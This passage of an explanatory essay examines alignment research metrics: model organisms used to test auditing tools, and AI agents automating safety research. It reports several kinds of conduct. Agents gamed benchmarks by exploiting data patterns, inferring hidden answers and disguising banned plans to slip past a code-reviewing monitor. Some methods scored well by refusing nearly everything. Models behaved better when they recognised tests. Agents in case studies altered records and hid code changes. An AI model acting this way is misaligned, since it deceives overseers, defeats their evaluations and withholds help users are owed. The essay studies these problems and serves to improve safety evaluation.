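Greenblatt's largest concern was that the test models would differ from the misaligned systems he fears most, so better scores on them might not be very useful. Today's models are bad at keeping secrets, so clever prompting easily exposes them, but he doesn't expect it to work on the systems that worry him. The AuditBench results fit his description, since the three best tools all work by prompting. Their lead over tools that read a model's internals could disappear or reverse with a model that hides its aims well.

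Marks shared part of this concern. He wrote that it would eventually be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from model organisms, because researchers might develop techniques that work only on them. Evidence published since March 2026 strengthens this objection.

One reason for doubt is that the method used to plant a flaw can make it easier or harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed it about equally often, which AuditBench had not done. Interpretability tools still succeeded far more often with some training methods than with others. The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original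 training data, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise.

This also changes how to interpret Minder's result with model diffing. His team's agent did well partly because extra training on a narrow subject leaves an obvious trace in a model's activity, even when the model processes unrelated text. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace.

Planting can also make a flaw unrealistically hard to find. Wang and colleagues examined 19 models from the Szablewski collection and found that one tool for reading a model's internals worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Crude training had apparently damaged some models in a way that hid the planted flaw. So researchers can't correct for unrealistic test models by assuming that every score is a little too high.

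The most direct test of tools on natural behaviour is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a project that Marks supervised. An AI system searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, the model Gemma made an error in 26 of 30 attempts to describe what a short piece of code did. When the system renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

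The researchers then showed another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They offered it three tools for reading a model's internals, all of a kind that had helped in earlier auditing games. None improved its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted flaw often shows up as a concept that is out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. A natural error usually comes from something already in the prompt, and the tools' outputs rarely linked that cause to its effect.

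This is a serious warning, but it doesn't isolate the difference between planted and natural flaws. The AI model also had a different task, predicting the effect of an edit to a known prompt instead of discovering an unknown flaw. And the researchers excluded tools that intervene in the model, since using one would have come close to running the experiment.

Shenoy and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They usually trained their add-on on an ordinary model and then used it on copies with new flaws, but here they trained it on an AuditBench model that already had a planted flaw. The model described that flaw 8–10 per cent of the time, compared with 22–26 per cent under the usual method and zero without the add-on. A company auditing its own model for flaws from ordinary training would face this harder case, because the flaws would already be there when it trained the add-on.

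An unnamed commenter on Marks's post suggested that features may be the wrong concepts for describing how language models think, and that dangerous patterns might exist in a form that current tools can't detect. Marks's metric doesn't assume that features are the right concepts, because an investigator can use any tool, including plain conversation. But if planted flaws show up in features and natural ones don't, the metric will favour tools based on the wrong concepts. The findings so far fit both this explanation and the simpler one that the tools need more work.

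Marks had suggested testing auditors on real models whose faults people discovered after release, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it was sycophantic. Researchers could then check whether an investigator finds those faults, but they couldn't tell how many others it missed. The main advantage of planting flaws is that researchers can tell what an investigator missed.

Kane and colleagues have taken a step in this direction by fine-tuning a small fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. They expect a model that already has the tendency to pick it up more easily. Other researchers had found that one Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. After training with 5 per cent of the parameters, the model showed this behaviour 64 per cent as strongly as after training with all of them. The figure was zero for angry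 outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which those researchers had not found in this model.

Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor must also suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, and Marks thinks forming the right hypothesis is almost all of the work.

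## What happens when a metric is optimised hard?

Until recently, only human researchers competed on a metric, and they might have time to try a few dozen methods. In 2026 AI agents began to do this work too. An agent can propose a method, run the experiment, read the score and try again, so a team of agents can try hundreds or thousands of methods. A field that uses agents can gain more from a good metric, but a bad one can also mislead it faster.

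A variation on the earlier example of a funder choosing between projects shows both effects. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with a method's true value. The top-scoring method has an expected true value of 0.93 when chosen from 20 methods and 1.62 when chosen from 1,000. Now suppose each method has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a shortcut that earns a nearly perfect score but is worth nothing. A team that tries 20 methods has a 2 per cent chance of finding the shortcut, and a team that tries 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. Real agents may find it sooner, because they learn from their scores and can copy what worked for others.

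### Nine agents and one number

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means using a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The weak "teacher" had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong "student" had 4 billion. The teacher judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and the student had to learn the task from these judgements, including the mistaken ones. A student that only copied its teacher would end up no better. Wen and colleagues scored each training method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

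$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the student reaches 75 per cent, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The score becomes noisy if the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. An error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes this PGR by 0.05, but would change it by 0.25 if the gap were only four points.

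Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example, going from 0.23 to 0.97 would raise the student's accuracy from 64.6 to 79.4 per cent.

The result is impressive even though the comparison favoured the agents. The people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the people's code. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test data into validation data, which researchers use to choose between methods, so 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance a little.

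The agents did much better when each began with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, they still got almost three times the human score, but they soon settled on similar ideas, like the researchers in Zollman's model who could all see one another's results.

### From the test to other problems

The agents had developed their methods on chat data. Wen and colleagues then applied two of them to mathematics and code, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on what the student could do before training, and the student was much weaker at code.

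Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production", which is a little strong for a single trial. Anthropic's shorter account calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method needed the untrained model to have fairly definite preferences between replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help, though Wen and colleagues had tried only a simple way of eliciting them. Still, the failure supports their view that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

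The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. Some found patterns in the mathematics and coding data that gave away the answers, so they no longer needed the teacher. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge, kept whichever training run happened to score best, or worked out hidden test answers from changes in their scores. Anthropic disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the data difficult to exploit, but they had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

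Testing on unfamiliar examples didn't always expose the shortcuts. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder mathematics and coding problems to catch them, but those problems contained the same giveaway patterns, so the shortcuts still worked. Wen and colleagues now advise developing methods on several data sets and testing them on entirely new ones.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a study with stronger safeguards. Teams of five agents, now using Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small, openly available models to avoid ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Each team worked on one failure for up to 48 hours, and each method it tried got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip.

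The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Shares of 80, 80 and 10 per cent give 40 per cent overall, and if a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

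The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues then tested them in ways the agents hadn't been able to optimise for. The top method for each failure beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the failure in conversations run by Petri, the automated red-teaming program.

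A monitoring system found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. In two thirds of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a banned plan to get it past the AI system that reviewed their code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models may not do so.

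### Why the August gains transferred better

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent, meaning it made the model worse on the second. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods produced almost no average change on tests the teams hadn't seen.

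Scoring models on a single benchmark also rewarded them for refusing everything. Chen and colleagues rejected some methods for refusing too many harmless requests. On two of the jailbreak benchmarks, those methods had closed 80 and 95 per cent of the gap, compared with 29 and 43 per cent for the accepted methods. One rejected model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests, and a model like that could have won without a separate check on helpfulness.

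The agents also had less information to exploit. In April they submitted answers to test questions, and they could learn something about the hidden answers from each score. In August they submitted a trained model without seeing any test questions, and another AI system had to approve their code first.

However, the August transfer tests were also easier to pass. A method only had to improve on the original version of a fairly small model, while the April method had to work on a production model with production data. Chen and colleagues tried something closer to production, using Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, its best solution closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the agents were optimising Petri scores, and those percentages are also Petri scores, so this did not test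 transfer.

The agents may not have needed to optimise so hard. Petri rates conversations from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer. On prompt injection, the original model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. On deception, the mid-ranked method did about as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two failures, so they treat this as an open question. If the pattern holds more widely, a field could stop well short of the highest score and lose little real progress.

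They list several limits. The benchmarks and Petri are only proxies for how models behave in use, and some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They checked for lost ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, with tests too small to detect modest losses. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all of these methods passed the check.

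### Comparisons with human researchers

Both studies found that agents beat people, but they compared them in different ways.

| What the researchers compared | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| April: PGR on chat data | 0.23, from two people tuning four known methods | 0.97, from nine agents |
| August: average share of the deception gap closed | 20%, from six people's proposals | 85%, over several runs |
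| August: best method for each of seven failures | Behind on all seven, with 30 proposals in total | Ahead on all seven, with roughly 150 methods for each |

For the August study, 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to write each proposal. They couldn't see its score or revise it, while the agents could do both. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't regard the people's and agents' results as directly comparable.

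The size of the agents' lead on deception depends on which proposals are compared. The agents' average was more than four times the human average, but Anthropic says that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Across all seven failures, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human proposal, but they took 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human proposal had passed the ability check and scored above zero.

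Chen and colleagues also gave 30 teams of agents a human proposal to start from, and these teams did no better than 30 teams that chose their own direction. This fits a suggestion by Wen and colleagues that running many trials that each take few resources might make up for a lack of research taste. If so, Ngo's great researchers would have less of an advantage in choosing what to try, at least on problems where a metric can identify the good trials, though they might still be much better at choosing what to measure.

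### Models that do well only on the test

Developers can also over-optimise a score through training, without any agents searching for tricks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score of 0 per cent turned out to depend partly on the model recognising tests. In one set of tests, a model working for a fictional company had the chance to blackmail someone or sabotage a rival to get its way. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 prompts. But Anthropic said the model's tendency to suspect it was being tested made its behaviour in realistic situations harder to predict.

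Training can produce this result without anyone intending it. A model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test scores the same as one that behaves well everywhere. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Sonnet 4.5 became increasingly aware of tests during post-training, the stage after it learned to predict text.

When researchers suppressed some of this recognition, they found a rate of about 8 per cent. That is probably more informative than 0 per cent, although the situations were still artificial. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that even with its recognition suppressed, the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Some of the improvement was real, but the original score couldn't show how much.

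Anthropic chose not to report full results on these tests for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said that the model often said it was being tested and probably recognised other tests without saying so. Running more of the tests would not have solved the problem, because they were variants of only three scenarios.

Training a model on situations similar to those in a test can also make its score misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas like those in the blackmail tests. The model then misbehaved less on the tests, but separate automated audits found no improvement. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

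This also helps explain the results for Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report that its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero after it trained on artificial scenarios of this kind. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

They had more success with training that looked less like the test. In one data set, people described ethical dilemmas and an AI system gave them advice. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better in the wider audits. The test scores alone would have made the two kinds of training seem equally good, apart from the amount of data each needed.

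Clauday reports that training on good responses to test-like cases cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent, and that training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included cut it to 3 per cent.

Progress on the blackmail tests didn't solve the wider problem they were meant to represent. In July 2026 Anthropic's alignment blog published new case studies in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or coached a person who was acting for them. These cases can become new tests, but developers could repeat the mistake of training on cases that resemble the tests.

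### Scored research and harder questions

Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrasted these with problems that are harder to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. If other researchers choose problems the same way, agents will speed up the parts of alignment research that already have benchmarks, but not the harder parts.

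Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research gives reasons to expect this. People can score some alignment work, such as reducing sycophancy or improving weak-to-strong supervision, but conceptual research, which he considers the hardest to evaluate, may also be the hardest to automate. Research on making AI more capable has plenty of metrics, so it could move ahead in the meantime. Cost also encourages automation, since Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a human researcher.

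The postponed questions may be the ones where mistakes matter most. Carlsmith points out that a company can usually try again after a failed training run, but might not get a second chance after trusting a flawed argument that a system is safe.

Developers can't safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to study proxies, such as honesty tests and model organisms, and judge how well the results apply to the real system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) classes this judgement among tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically get wrong. AI agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without trying to deceive anyone. Better scores on the proxies would not fix this if people misjudged what the scores meant.

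Wen and colleagues hope that automation will give people more time for harder questions. People could hand well-defined problems to agents and concentrate on the vaguer, riskier ideas that those problems now take time away from. But Wen and colleagues also expect the main bottleneck to become the design of tests that agents can't exploit. If they're right, the people freed from scored research may have to spend much of their time designing and maintaining the tests.

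They also hope, more ambitiously, that scored problems could help train judgement on unscored ones. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked on many kinds of task, people could act as the weak teacher and train AI systems to evaluate work that is hard to check. Anthropic's example is deciding on the scope of a research project.

Carlsmith suggests experiments that could support this. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people who missed the mistakes to spot them. They could also have models forecast events that happened after their training data ended. In both cases the researchers know the answer, so they can score a method for judging conceptual work before using it on unanswered questions. He is more wary of training AI systems on clear metrics until their general ability carries over to everything else. That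 might require much more powerful systems, with a greater risk that they would scheme (deliberately work against their developers to gain power).

These proposals are worth trying, but they depend on methods transferring from one task to another. The April agents' best method scored half as high on code as on mathematics, and another method had no measurable effect in production. Nobody could calculate a PGR on a task without known answers, because its ceiling comes from training on correct answers.

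Carlsmith's approach to such tasks is to train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. He accepts that this fails if the model is manipulating the evidence. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, though it wasn't necessarily manipulating the evidence. A model that could tell which problems people could check might do its best work only on those.
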